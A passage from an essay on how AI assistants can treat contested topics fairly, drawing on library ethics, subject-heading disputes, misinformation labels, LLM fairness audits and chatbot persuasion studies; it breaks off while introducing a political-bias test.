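An assistant could easily misrepresent the fluoride debate. Saying "Experts are divided on fluoride" would be false balance, because experts agree that fluoride protects teeth. Saying "The science supports fluoridation" would present a value judgment as a finding. Dismissing the worry about IQ as a myth would treat a question as settled when toxicologists still consider it open.

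### When the consensus changes

Dearden expected some controversial questions to become settled. His example was the far side of the moon, which people could argue about until a spacecraft photographed it. Settled questions can also become contested. In a survey of American economists in the late 1970s, 90% agreed that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with others across the border in Pennsylvania, and found no loss of jobs. By 2013 a panel of leading economists was split almost evenly on whether a moderate rise would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work. An AI assistant in 1980 would have been justified in reporting a consensus, but it would have served its users better by adding that the consensus rested on theory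 and rather weak data.

Libraries deal with this by replacing old editions. Whether a book is up to date is one of ALA's criteria for keeping it. A public library that still lends a 1975 guide to stomach ulcers, with its advice about stress and bland food, should get rid of it because doctors now know that a bacterium causes many ulcers. A company cannot remove old guides from a trained model in the same way, so an assistant needs to check recent sources on anything that might have changed and tell the user how old its information is.

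Institutions can also declare a question settled too soon. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped that May, after scientists and the American government had started to take the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. The origin of the virus is still in dispute. People who had been told that only cranks asked about it had good reason to be less trusting the next time they were told a question was settled.

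None of this makes a fringe claim more likely to be true. Barry Marshall, who drank a culture of bacteria in 1984 to support his claim that they cause ulcers, is famous because he turned out to be right, but most people who reject a medical consensus are wrong. Other doctors accepted his claim because they could find the same bacteria in their own patients and cure them with antibiotics. If a user cites Marshall in defence of a theory about vaccines, an assistant can ask what comparable evidence other doctors could check for themselves.

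## Labels, names and warnings

A writer who has weighed the evidence fairly can still slant an answer through the names she uses for the people in it. Librarians face this problem whenever they put a sticker on a spine or choose a subject heading. ALA's current rules are in *Labeling and Rating Systems*, which its council adopted on 29 May 2025. ALA accepts directional aids, which only help people find an item, but opposes prejudicial labels, which warn people off an item or try to shape their opinion of it.

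Coloured dots on reference books and "mystery" stickers on novels are directional aids. Prejudicial labels rest on a value judgment about a work's content, language or themes, or about its author's views. ALA's *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A*, last updated in 2019, covers some harder cases. A library that marks Christian novels with a cross but leaves other religious fiction unmarked suggests that it prefers Christianity. Even a catalogue note that a graphic novel "contains mild violence" breaks the rules, because the library is assuming that everyone in town objects to the same things.

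ALA lets staff answer questions about ratings and point people to reviews, so a parent who asks can still find out whether a film is violent. Without that allowance, the ruling on violence would seem too strict, since plenty of parents would want to know. An assistant could likewise say whether a film is violent when a user asks, without attaching a warning every time the film comes up.

ALA admits that many classification and subject heading systems "reflect outdated or limited views" and asks libraries to review them regularly. It also warns that directional aids, even well-meant ones, act as prejudicial labels if they restrict access or imply moral approval. If a library puts its LGBTQ novels on a separate shelf under a rainbow sign, some readers will find them faster, but a teenager who is afraid of being seen there may stay away.

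An accurate label can also lower a reader's opinion of a book. The heading "Holocaust denial literature" puts most people off, and ALA has no explicit exception for descriptions that are true but unflattering. The best defence of the heading is that it identifies what the book argues and that cataloguers apply it to every book that argues the same thing.

### From "Illegal aliens" to "Noncitizens"

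The US Library of Congress maintains a list of standard subject headings that libraries in many countries use. Each subject gets one official heading, so when people disagree about what to call something, a cataloguer has to pick a name, and most patrons never learn that anyone made a choice. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Classification as Colonization* (2025) cites an argument by Emily Drabinski, one of the critics of neutrality in Denver, that the apparent technical objectivity of catalogues hides their bias.

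In March 2016, the library announced that it would cancel the heading "Illegal aliens". In a message that IFLA reposted, a member of the library's staff explained that the phrase had become pejorative and that people often misunderstood the broader heading "Aliens". Cataloguers would use "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" instead. Within weeks, Diane Black, a Republican member of Congress, introduced a bill to stop the change, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*.

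The library backed down. Congress then passed a law requiring more openness about how the library approves headings, and in 2017 the library told cataloguers to propose "neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology". It did not define "neutral" there or anywhere else in its manuals (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity*, 2026).

On 12 November 2021 the library replaced "Illegal aliens" with two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". The word "illegal" now describes an act and not a person, a distinction the Associated Press had adopted in its stylebook in 2013. Both sides criticized the compromise. A critic quoted in infoDOCKET's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive “Illegal Aliens” Subject Headings* (2021) attributed the change to "a progressive preference to control language" and not to common or legal usage. An ALA committee had recommended "Undocumented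 immigrants", and some librarians objected that the new headings kept the word "illegal".

As of March 2026, Bailund and colleagues described the old heading as defunct. It remains a cross-reference in the Library of Congress record for "Noncitizens", along with "Illegal immigrants", "Undocumented immigrants" and more than a dozen other terms. In a catalogue that uses these references, a patron can search for any of these terms and find the same books.

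Avoiding judgment can also make a heading less accurate. Bailund and colleagues studied proposals that the library rejected between July 2005 and December 2024. In 2008 it refused "Water scarcity" because the existing heading, "Water-supply", did not require a judgment about how much water there was. It accepted "Blackface" but cut from the proposed definition the statement that such caricatures are usually meant to insult people of African descent. Bailund and colleagues conclude that equity should replace neutrality as the standard for headings. Their evidence on water supports a smaller change, because hydrologists can measure a shortage and a cataloguer can therefore justify naming it on grounds of accuracy alone.

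### The Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to rename the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". On 18 February, the Library of Congress circulated 45 related revisions to its headings and closed comments the same day, instead of allowing the usual three weeks. Fox (2026) follows the change from there in *Library of Congress*. The new heading, "America, Gulf of", took effect in mid-March 2025.

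The library's reason was that it defers to the US Board on Geographic Names, according to *Round Up about the “Gulf of ‘America’”* (2025) in the WAML Information Bulletin, a newsletter for map librarians. This was its usual practice, but it had a choice. Fox cites a rare-book cataloguer, Matthew Haugen, who pointed out that under the library's manual, cataloguers should prefer the board's names but also consult other authorities. The library departs from the board by using "Great Britain" instead of "United Kingdom".

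ALA's Subject Analysis Committee objected to changing the heading "Gulf of Mexico" to "Gulf of America" in a letter printed in Stephen's Lighthouse's *And this is what it can look like*. The committee argued that headings should follow the words that published works use, and that the new name was less than a month old. It added that Trump's order covered only the American continental shelf, up to the sea boundary with Mexico and Cuba, while the heading covers the whole Gulf. The Library of Congress's list of revisions (2025) places the Bay of Campeche, on the Mexican coast, and the Gulf's naval campaigns of the Second World War under "Gulf of America". The library kept "Gulf of Mexico" as a cross-reference, which helps patrons find the books but doesn't make the official name any less political.

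The Associated Press also has to pick one name, but it kept "Gulf of Mexico", while mentioning "Gulf of America", because it has readers in countries that Trump's order does not bind. It accepted the change from "Denali" to "Mount McKinley" because the mountain is entirely inside the United States. Anyone can check whether the agency applies this rule consistently, whatever they think of Trump.

Trump renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America" on 27 August 2026. Fox reported that the Library of Congress proposed the matching heading on 3 September and approved it on 11 September, this time with no comment period. It justified this by citing a 1947 law on standardizing place names among federal departments. Fox calls the eight days astounding for a division known for its slowness, and presumes that the library feared retribution. In 2025 she had contrasted the Gulf change with the more than five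 years it took to change "Illegal aliens". She suspected then that the library had obeyed before anyone told it to, but acknowledged that she did not know whether it had received instructions. Routine deference to the board does not easily explain the speed in either case.

On 25 September, Library and Archives Canada announced its own heading, "Ontario, Lake", and told its staff to stop using the American one, according to Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026).

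One American catalogue editor had already decided to keep the old name. Writing on Everybody's Libraries, he explains that a heading should use words readers will search for, respect both readers and the people connected with the thing it names, and match other libraries' headings so that libraries can share records. "Lake America" did badly on the first two, and his software could handle a mismatch with other libraries. His criteria are sensible but can conflict, as they did over "Illegal aliens", a phrase that many people searched for and many others found insulting.

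An assistant has less need than a library to match anyone's records, and it can put both names in one sentence. Rand McNally (2026), the map publisher, prints the new name with the old one in parentheses where there is room. An assistant could write "Lake Ontario, which the US government now calls Lake America" the first time and "Lake Ontario" after that. It needn't correct a user who prefers "Lake America."

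### An assistant's words and caveats

Place names are easier to handle than most political terms because everyone agrees on which place they mean. "Gender-affirming care" and "sex-change treatment" imply different views of what the treatment does. An assistant can sometimes avoid both terms by naming the specific treatment, such as puberty blockers or surgery, which is also more informative. When opposing groups have names for themselves, it can use both names ("pro-life" and "pro-choice") or describe both groups by their position on abortion law. Calling one group "pro-choice" and the other "anti-choice" would take a side.

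The choice of term may affect opinions less than campaigners expect. In a 2013 study of American attitudes to immigration, Jennifer Merolla and colleagues tested "illegal", "undocumented" and "unauthorized", and found that the term made little difference to support for legalization. The framing of the policy mattered more. An assistant's makers should therefore worry at least as much about which facts an answer puts first as about which term it uses. They still have good reason to avoid insulting words, which offend people even when they don't change opinions.

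Caveats need similar care. A user can judge how much to rely on a number if the assistant adds, "This estimate comes from only 82 schools." She learns nothing about the evidence from "This is a sensitive topic, and some people find this view harmful," which is much like ALA's example of a warning about mild violence. Suppose one user asks for the best case for more immigration and another asks for the best case for less. Adding a paragraph of objections only to the second answer would be like putting a warning sticker on one side's book, even if every objection were true.

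### "Funded by", "controversial" and "discredited"

An assistant comes closest to labelling books when it describes its sources. Suppose a user asks about rent control, and the assistant finds a relevant report by a research institute funded mostly by a landlords' association.

Before calling the institute "a group funded by landlords", the assistant needs a document such as an annual report or a tax filing, and it should know roughly what share of the institute's funding comes from landlords and whether that funding is current. A small grant from ten years ago would make the description true but misleading. The funding is relevant because landlords gain if voters reject rent control, but it doesn't show that the report is wrong. The assistant should also say when a tenants' union has paid for a study on the other side, because disclosing only one side's funding turns a useful fact into a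 prejudicial label.

Calling the institute "a controversial group" requires evidence that people have seriously objected to it, but almost any group with a position on rent control has critics. Readers can't tell from the word who those critics are or what they object to. An assistant that uses it without knowing of a particular objection is only telling the user to be wary. If the assistant knows that two economists criticized the report for leaving out small landlords, it can write that instead.

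Calling the institute "a discredited group" requires much more evidence. Competent people must have found serious errors that the institute could not answer, and those errors must run through its main work. One bad report on rents would justify calling that report discredited, but not the institute. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism easily qualifies as discredited, because investigators found that he had misrepresented his patients' cases and *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010. When the evidence is this strong, an assistant that says only "controversial" creates false balance.

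### Reliability scores beside the answer

NewsGuard tries to spare readers this work by scoring each news site out of 100. On 12 May 2026 it announced that its browser extension would display these scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. In an example from NewsGuard (2026), ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian government's news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings. The extension displayed TASS's score of 15 and advised the user to "proceed with maximum caution". The scores and warnings come from the extension, not from OpenAI or Google, so only subscribers see them.

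ALA would object to a library doing the same. Its 2019 guidance describes any private group's ratings as subjective and likely to prejudice people, whatever the group's politics, and tells libraries to keep them out of catalogue records. The 2025 text is a little softer. ALA still considers using or endorsing a rating system a violation of the Library Bill of Rights, but it recognizes that some libraries import records that already contain ratings. Those libraries must make the source of each rating clear, and including a rating without attribution is itself a violation. Removing a rating that a publisher printed on a DVD could count as censorship.

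NewsGuard's extension satisfies the rule on attribution, because subscribers know whose scores they are reading. They also chose to install it, so it resembles a review guide that a patron brings to the library. If OpenAI built the scores into every reply, it would be more like a library that puts stickers on its books. Republican politicians have accused NewsGuard of bias against conservative sites, which it denies, and many users would reasonably want to know who produced the scores before trusting them.

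The case for ratings is that people can't judge a site they have never heard of. NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, argues that users have "no way to know" that a source is propaganda unless NewsGuard tells them. That is an exaggeration for TASS, whose ownership anyone can look up in a minute, but it is much closer to the truth for partisan sites that imitate local newspapers. NewsGuard's own audit found that chatbots almost never identified these sites. ALA's confidence in readers also assumes they are using a library, where someone has already selected the books, not the open web.

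It is less clear how badly users need this protection. NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time when asked about controversial news. It called the results alarming, though the rate was below the 35% it had reported the previous August. Chatbots did surprisingly well in NPR's test of 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia.

A single score also doesn't show which standards a site failed or whether a particular claim is true, which are the things a reader most needs to know. A NewsGuard score of 15, for example, is a total across nine journalistic criteria, though subscribers can open a longer explanation. TASS may well be right about when a Russian border post closes, but it is much less trustworthy about who shelled the post. An assistant could instead write "according to TASS, which the Russian government owns". Like "funded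 by landlords", this is a fact that a user can check without trusting anyone's scoring.

### Whether labels change what people believe

NewsGuard's extension has had a good test, although not inside a chatbot. In 2020 Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked a randomly chosen group of Americans to install it, so that ratings appeared in their search results and social media feeds. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968. After three weeks they detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites. The ratings did not make people less likely to believe popular falsehoods about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. Those who had read the most misinformation showed signs of improvement, but most people had rarely visited unreliable sites to begin with, so the labels could do little to change what they read.

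Drawing attention to the publisher doesn't seem to help much either. Nicholas Dias and colleagues found in 2020 that putting a prominent publisher's logo on headlines had almost no effect on how accurate people judged them to be. The sentence about TASS may therefore have little effect too, though a logo doesn't tell readers who owns a publisher.

Warnings about particular claims work better. Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments involving more than 14,000 participants and reported that fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false posts by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. The warnings also worked on people who distrusted fact-checkers, but reduced their belief only about half as much. Participants judged posts in a survey, where a label is hard to miss, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

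Katherine Clayton and colleagues found that the label "Rated false" lowered belief in false headlines more than "Disputed" did. They also found that a general warning about misleading articles made people slightly less likely to believe true headlines as well as false ones. A standing notice that an assistant "can make mistakes" may have a similar effect, because it doesn't help users tell doubtful sentences from sound ones.

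Labelling only some items can make people more willing to share the unlabelled ones. In an experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When the researchers marked some of the false headlines, people were willing to share only 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the unmarked false ones, apparently because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that someone had checked. Marking true headlines as verified removed this effect. An assistant that flags one of five sources as weak therefore needs to tell the user whether it checked the other four.

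## Answering a question without judging it

A reference librarian can find out what a person needs before deciding what to show him, whereas a warning label looks the same to everyone. The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), ALA's reference division, publishes guidelines on how to do this. RUSA's *Documents by Topic* lists the 2023 edition as current, and a library blog reproduces its text in English and Chinese as *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024).

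### The reference interview

Suppose a man comes to the desk and asks where the books on guns are. RUSA warns that people often start with what they think a librarian can answer or what they feel comfortable telling a stranger. So the librarian asks an open question, such as "What would you like to find out about guns?" He replies that his state is debating a bill on rifles and he wants to know how it would affect him. She then narrows the search with closed questions, such as whether he knows the bill's number and whether he wants the full text or a summary.

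Next she restates the request ("You want to know what the bill says about rifles people already own?") and waits for him to confirm it. This lets him correct any assumptions she has made, such as guessing from his hunting jacket that he opposes the bill and wants arguments against it. RUSA tells library workers to reflect on their implicit biases and to avoid expressing judgment, "especially for controversial or sensitive topics".

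When the librarian searches, she asks the patron what he has already tried, lets him see the screen and explains her choice of sources. She might tell him that she picked the legislature's website because it has the latest text of the bill, and two summaries because their publishers disagree about it. He can then object to her choices, which he could not do if she just handed him printouts.

A draft of RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022) had staff focus on a person's stated need "rather than redirecting them to something preferred by the library worker". The final text, as the blog reproduces it, omits that sentence but still has librarians check whether the results meet the person's needs. Librarians can be tempted to redirect people to material they prefer themselves. When this man asked about rifles he already owns,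 a librarian who supports gun control could give him an excellent report on shootings. Everything in it might be true, but it wouldn't answer his question.

The final version also has a separate section on evaluation, which says librarians should help people judge a source's accuracy, authority and bias, for instance by reading what others have written about it. Librarians avoid judging the patron or the subject but do judge the sources, so RUSA doesn't share the extreme form of neutrality that Jaeger and Jennings-Roche criticized.

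Before the patron leaves, the librarian asks whether he has what he needs. If the question is beyond her library, she explains why and refers him to a specialist or another institution.

There is some evidence that patrons like this approach. Kwon and Gregory, in *The Effects of Librarians' Behavioral Performance on User Satisfaction*, compared 422 transcripts of online reference chats with surveys of the patrons involved. Patrons were more satisfied when librarians followed six of the ten kinds of recommended behaviour studied. But satisfied patrons did not necessarily receive correct answers.

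AI assistants usually skip the reference interview and answer the question as worded. This is often sensible because a reply takes seconds and the user can rephrase, whereas a librarian who misunderstands may waste a patron's afternoon. An assistant should ask first when the possible meanings would lead to very different answers, as with a request for "information about guns". Like a librarian, an assistant can also steer people away from what they asked for, as when a user requests the best argument against background checks and receives two paragraphs on gun deaths.

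### Information and advice

The man now asks whether he would have to register his own rifle under the bill. The librarian can show him the page of the bill that defines which rifles are covered, but she won't tell him whether his is one of them. Librarians generally give legal and medical information but not legal or medical advice.

In *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, Bunge bases this rule mainly on competence. Interpreting a statute or a blood test takes years of legal or medical training that a librarian doesn't have. Her skill is in finding the statute and showing people how to use it. Bunge admits that the line between explaining how to use a source and explaining what an entry in it means is often fine. He recommends being candid about the limits of the service, and passes on a warning from Peter Schanck, a writer on law libraries, not to give patrons the impression that "This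 is the law", because there may be a more recent ruling that the library doesn't have.

Bunge also gives a reason that does not depend on the librarian's training. He borrows three models of professional relationships from the philosopher Michael Bayles. Under paternalism, the professional decides what is good for the client. Under a contract, the two are equals, which is unrealistic when one knows far more about the subject. Bunge prefers the third model, a fiduciary relationship, in which the better-informed person owes the client special duties but still respects the client's judgment. A librarian is an expert on sources, Bunge writes, but not on "the inquirer's values" or goals. So even a librarian who had a medical degree and could explain a drug's side effects would have to let the patient decide whether a few more months of life were worth them.

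The argument from competence is weaker for an AI assistant than for a librarian. Leading models have been passing medical and law exams for years, and someone who can't afford a lawyer may get a better reading of a bill from an assistant than from anyone else available to him. An assistant could reasonably tell the man that his rifle seems to meet the bill's definition, and quote the clause. Because it cannot examine the rifle and may not know about recent amendments, it should also tell him what it has assumed about the rifle and when the stakes justify paying a lawyer.

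The argument from values applies fully to an assistant. If an assistant tells the man that the bill probably covers his rifle, a lawyer could check that interpretation. But whether he should oppose the bill depends on what he cares about, and no exam result qualifies an assistant to answer that question for him.

### When the information is dangerous

Non-judgment is easy to defend when a patron wants to read a bill, but harder when the request is alarming. *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach* (Rootes, 2003) describes how Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, tested it in 1976. He visited six public and seven academic libraries and tried to seem like a person of questionable character. He asked the reference librarians for information about making an explosive, and whether it could blow up a suburban house. None of them refused on ethical grounds. Hauptman accused those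 who helped him of following professional habit without making an ethical judgment of their own.

Later researchers tried other subjects. In a 1989 version, Dowd asked librarians for material on preparing an illegal drug. Their responses varied, but nobody refused outright, according to *Attitudes of UK Librarians and Librarianship Students to Ethical Issues* (Ball and Oppenheim, 2005). For *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?* (Juznic, Urbanija and colleagues, 2001), researchers posing as patrons asked Slovenian public librarians about suicide, necrophilia and photographs of corpses. The librarians were not shocked and did not seem to notice that they faced an ethical dilemma.

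Van Otterlo (2018), in *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias*, admires the Slovenian librarians for keeping to their professional standards, and contrasts them with Facebook, which planned to predict which of its users might kill themselves. But the study he quotes concludes only that the librarians met the need for information "as much as they felt inclined to do so", and a librarian can avoid judging a suicidal patron by paying him very little attention. American Libraries asked a better question in 1983, when it invited opinions on whether it is ethical to help a student find a suicide manual, "and is that all you do?" A librarian can take such a request seriously and also ask whether the person is all right. An assistant should not give suicide methods to someone who may be in danger, but it can decline kindly and tell them where to get immediate help.

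British librarians mostly share the attitude that Hauptman criticized. Ball and Oppenheim surveyed 100 librarians and 114 library students in 2003, and asked about a violent-looking person who wants a book on fighting techniques and hints that he might use them on someone. Of the librarians, 76% disagreed that withholding the book could be permissible, as did 66.3% of the students. These answers may not match what the respondents do at work. Only 6% of the librarians approved of giving some patrons special treatment, yet one respondent could not believe there was "a single librarian in the world" who didn't speed up requests from friends.

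Hauptman (1991), in *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information*, wrote that librarians had published virtually nothing on ethics before his experiment. Afterwards they argued about whether neutrality had displaced responsibility. In the same journal issue, Rosemary Du Mont traced how librarians' sense of duty had widened from the collection to the staff, then to library users and to society. She noted that advocates of social responsibility had never agreed on a moral principle to explain why librarians had this duty to society or which problems they should take on. Their work would have given little help to a librarian deciding how to answer Hauptman.

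Bunge is more useful. He sees a conflict between a librarian's duty to her patron and her duty to people he might hurt, so she should consider how likely and how serious the harm would be. She may refuse if she has "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" that the patron intends violence, but not on vague suspicion. Bunge thinks Hauptman was wrong to describe the conflict as one between professional and personal ethics, because a librarian free to act on her personal ethics could turn away a patron who asked about birth control. He also cites John Swan's reply to Hauptman that "Reading about bomb building is not the same as bombing", which is in keeping with Swan's earlier defense of the public's access to untruth.

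Hauptman's request is a close case by Bunge's standard. His disreputable appearance proved nothing, but he came close to stating a purpose when he asked whether an explosive would destroy a house. A good reference interview would have included a question about what he was working on, so the librarians who helped him may have been at fault for haste as much as for neutrality.

Hauptman saw a place for neutrality. Luo's *Ethical Issues in Reference* lists the features of ethical reference service from Hauptman's later book, which include serving all patrons "equally and objectively" and keeping personal commitments out of the work. Hauptman added that librarians should not sacrifice everything to provide information. Bunge's position is similar, though the two would put the limit in different places.

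An assistant knows less than a librarian about the person asking, but it receives similar requests from thousands of people. Bunge recommends asking, following Kant, whether one would do the same in a later, similar case. An assistant will face those later cases, so its makers have to choose a policy for everyone who might send the same message. The assistant can also write instructions on request and correct the user's mistakes. These are good reasons to refuse on a small number of very dangerous subjects, but not to hold back on abortion or gun control, where the user will at most come away with an opinion that the assistant's makers dislike.

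### How often librarians get it right

A librarian who never judges her patrons still fails them if she gives them wrong answers. Since the 1980s, librarians have repeated that they answer only about 55% of reference questions correctly. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) reviews the 1986 article by Peter Hernon and Charles McClure behind this "55 percent rule". Hernon and McClure sent library students posing as patrons to 26 American libraries with factual questions answerable from government publications. Staff answered 241 of 390 questions correctly (62%). The 55% figure was an estimate that also drew on earlier studies, with results between 50% and 62%.

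The rule has many critics. Tewell points out that people don't typically ask short, unusual factual questions at a reference desk, and that the students may sometimes have put their questions to support staff by mistake. Whitlatch wanted tests to cover every type of question and to measure more than accuracy. Hubbertz, whom Tewell cites, objected that the people tested were not all asked the same questions. He thought such tests were better for ranking libraries than for measuring how good their service is.

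Dudak's *The Myth of Half Right Reference* traces the figure to a different study, a 1983 survey that asked 60 library outlets in Maryland the same 40 questions. The researchers counted only complete answers as correct, which gave 55%. Dudak also counts cases where the librarian gave the patron a source containing the answer, directed him to the right part of the library or referred him elsewhere, which raises the figure to 80.7%. This is too generous, because the referrals account for 7.3 percentage points and nobody knows whether those patrons would have found an answer. Without the referrals, the figure is 73.4%.

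How the librarians failed matters more than which percentage is right. In Maryland, only 5.7% of responses were plainly incorrect. In Hernon and McClure's study, wrong information made up 64% of the failures, or nearly a quarter of all responses. A patron who gets a wrong answer, unlike one who gets no answer, doesn't know to keep looking. Anyone who tests an AI assistant should therefore count its wrong answers separately from its admissions that it doesn't know. Hernon and McClure also found that librarians made referrals in only 17% of interactions, although referral is the obvious step when a librarian can't answer a question.

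### Whether everyone gets the same service

Other researchers have posed as patrons to test whether librarians treat people equally. In 2006 Pnina Shachaf and Sarah Horowitz reported sending email questions to 23 large American research libraries under names that suggested different ethnic or religious backgrounds. Questions signed with African American or Arab-sounding names received less complete and less courteous replies than those with white Christian or Jewish names.

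Later results are mixed. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) summarizes two studies. In 2021 Hamer wrote to 24 English academic libraries as six invented people. The one with a Black African name got the worst service, and the one with a North Asian name got the best. In 2023 Vladoiu and colleagues found largely equal treatment in American libraries, with some favouritism towards a white woman's profile and, in academic libraries, a Black man's. Some librarians in these studies didn't provide the unbiased service they had presumably all promised.

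In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) gave a similar test to six language models, some open and some commercial, by having them play a university librarian answering emails. They found no sign that the models treated people differently by race or ethnicity, but found minor evidence of stereotyping against women in one model. The models did change their formality and vocabulary depending on whether the writer was, for example, a student or a professor, which Wang and colleagues regard as normal professional courtesy.

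The 2026 audit used three small open models: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B. Each answered 2,500 emails as an academic librarian and 2,500 as a public librarian, making 15,000 replies in all. The emails were identical in form except for details such as the name at the end, which suggested the sender's sex and race. The researchers trained statistical classifiers to guess the sender's sex or race from the words of the reply. If the classifiers did no better than chance, the replies contained no detectable difference.

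For race and ethnicity, no classifier beat the 16.7% chance level for six groups by a statistically significant margin. For sex, two of the three classifiers beat the 50% chance level on Llama's academic replies, by 3.6 and 5.8 percentage points. Most of this difference came from the word "Dear", which Llama used with the person's name to begin 66.1% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men.

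These results don't show that the models are fairer than human librarians. The human audits measured completeness and courtesy, while Wang and colleagues looked only at the 50 most common content words, so a model could have given one group worse sources in much the same vocabulary. Wang and colleagues describe their test as a first screen. All the emails were in standard English, although other researchers have found that models show stronger prejudice against speakers of African American English than against people whose race they are told directly. The questions were also uncontroversial, such as how to recover an email password, so the audits provide little evidence of how an assistant would treat two people with different politics who asked about gun control.

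### Whether an assistant should give its opinion

Suppose the man with the rifle has his copy of the bill and asks the librarian how she would vote on it. Most librarians would politely decline to answer, as Article 7 of the ALA's Code suggests. In the British survey, 68% even thought staff were not entitled to display their political or sexual views prominently through their dress. One manager explained that staff should be as approachable as possible. A patron who knows that the librarian opposes him may not come back, or may wonder what she left out of the search.

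An assistant has the same reason as a librarian to keep its opinions to itself. A gun owner who learns that it favours a ban may stop trusting its statistics, even if they are accurate. It also has a reason that hardly applies to librarians, because giving the same opinion to millions of people could shift public opinion in one direction. A librarian with strong opinions can influence a few patrons a week, and the librarian in the next town may disagree with her.

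Several experiments suggest that chatbots can shift people's political views. In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in conversations with American, Canadian and Polish voters. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the candidate shifted by around 10 points. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments the same year, with almost 77,000 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

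The researchers had told those chatbots to persuade people, but an ordinary assistant asked about gun control has no such instruction. In a 2024 study closer to ordinary use, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, without asking the models to support anyone. After five exchanges, Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. In a smaller experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, 299 Democrats and Republicans used chatbots that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. People tended to move towards the chatbot's political leaning even when it was not their own.

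None of these studies measured the effect of one sentence of opinion at the end of a balanced answer, which is probably much smaller than the effect of a whole conversation of advocacy. The models they tested are also out of date, though there is little reason to expect newer ones to be less persuasive. Even a small effect would support the case for reticence, because a shift of one point among millions of voters can decide a close election.

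People who sincerely ask for an opinion and receive a survey of other people's opinions may reasonably find the assistant evasive or patronising. An assistant that withholds its view for fear of persuading them seems to resemble Asheim's censor, who doubts that readers can cope with a book. But the censor deprives readers of arguments, whereas an assistant can give a user every good argument for a ban, including the ones that would convince her, without saying whether it supports the ban.

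The more serious objection is that reticence hides influence. If people are persuaded mainly by information, an assistant can sway them through its choice of facts without stating a view, and they may be less wary because it seems impartial. The voters in Potter's study shifted their views even though no one had asked the models to campaign. Bunge cites Swan's advice on a similar problem in libraries, which is that a librarian with a special connection to a reference work, perhaps as a reviewer or consultant, should tell the patron about it. The same reasoning supports publishing a model's known leanings, as Fisher and colleagues proposed, and the assistant should acknowledge them if a user asks.

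This is a strong case for disclosure, but a weaker one for giving opinions. A user who knows the assistant's opinion of one bill learns little about how it chose its facts on another, and a model may state a different opinion when someone rewords the question. So an assistant should normally keep its opinions on contested political and moral questions to itself, explain why in a sentence, and admit that it may still be biased. But if a user asks which of her two draft letters to a senator is clearer, the assistant should tell her.

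### A short exchange about gun control

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the United States should ban assault weapons. It might reply:

> It depends partly on evidence that is still unclear and partly on what you value. Researchers disagree about whether the federal ban from 1994 to 2004 reduced mass shootings. Most gun murders involve handguns, so a ban would probably have little effect on the total. Supporters say these rifles let one person kill many people quickly, and that preventing even a few massacres would justify a ban. Opponents say that millions of people own them lawfully, for sport or self-defense, and shouldn't lose that right because of what a few criminals do. Laws define "assault weapon" differently, so if you have a particular bill in mind, I can look at what it covers.

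She asks what the assistant itself thinks.

> I'd rather not take a side. A lot of people ask me about this, and I don't want to push them all the same way on a question that depends on how you weigh public safety against gun rights. I may well be biased, and that could have affected which facts I picked, so I'd like to know if either side looks weak to you. I can give you the best case for whichever side you find less convincing.

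She then asks whether laws that make parents lock up their guns save children's lives. The assistant has no reason to hold back, because she is asking about an effect that researchers have studied.

> Probably, yes. States with these laws tend to have fewer suicides and accidental shootings among young people, and the evidence is stronger than for most gun laws. That doesn't settle whether your state should have one. Some people object that a locked gun is harder to reach in an emergency.

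The second reply will still annoy some users, who would rather have a plain yes or no. The third may annoy others because it favours one side of a political argument. An assistant that refused to give it for that reason would withhold information from a parent who might want to buy a gun safe.

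## How even-handedness in AI assistants is defined and tested

Even-handedness means treating opposing sides by the same standard in willingness, quality, tone and use of evidence. Testing it requires putting many questions to an assistant and scoring the answers by a fixed rule, because one conversation about gun control can't show whether the assistant treats gun owners and their opponents alike. Researchers and companies score even-handedness in several ways, and their results can differ widely. In the summer of 2026, one test found that a ChatGPT model mostly argued for the left, and another found that a ChatGPT model mostly wrote balanced text.

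### Matched requests

Anthropic tests Claude by asking for the same kind of help twice, once from each side. A tester might request an essay defending Democratic health policy and then one defending Republican health policy. As Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains, a grader then checks the answers for three things:

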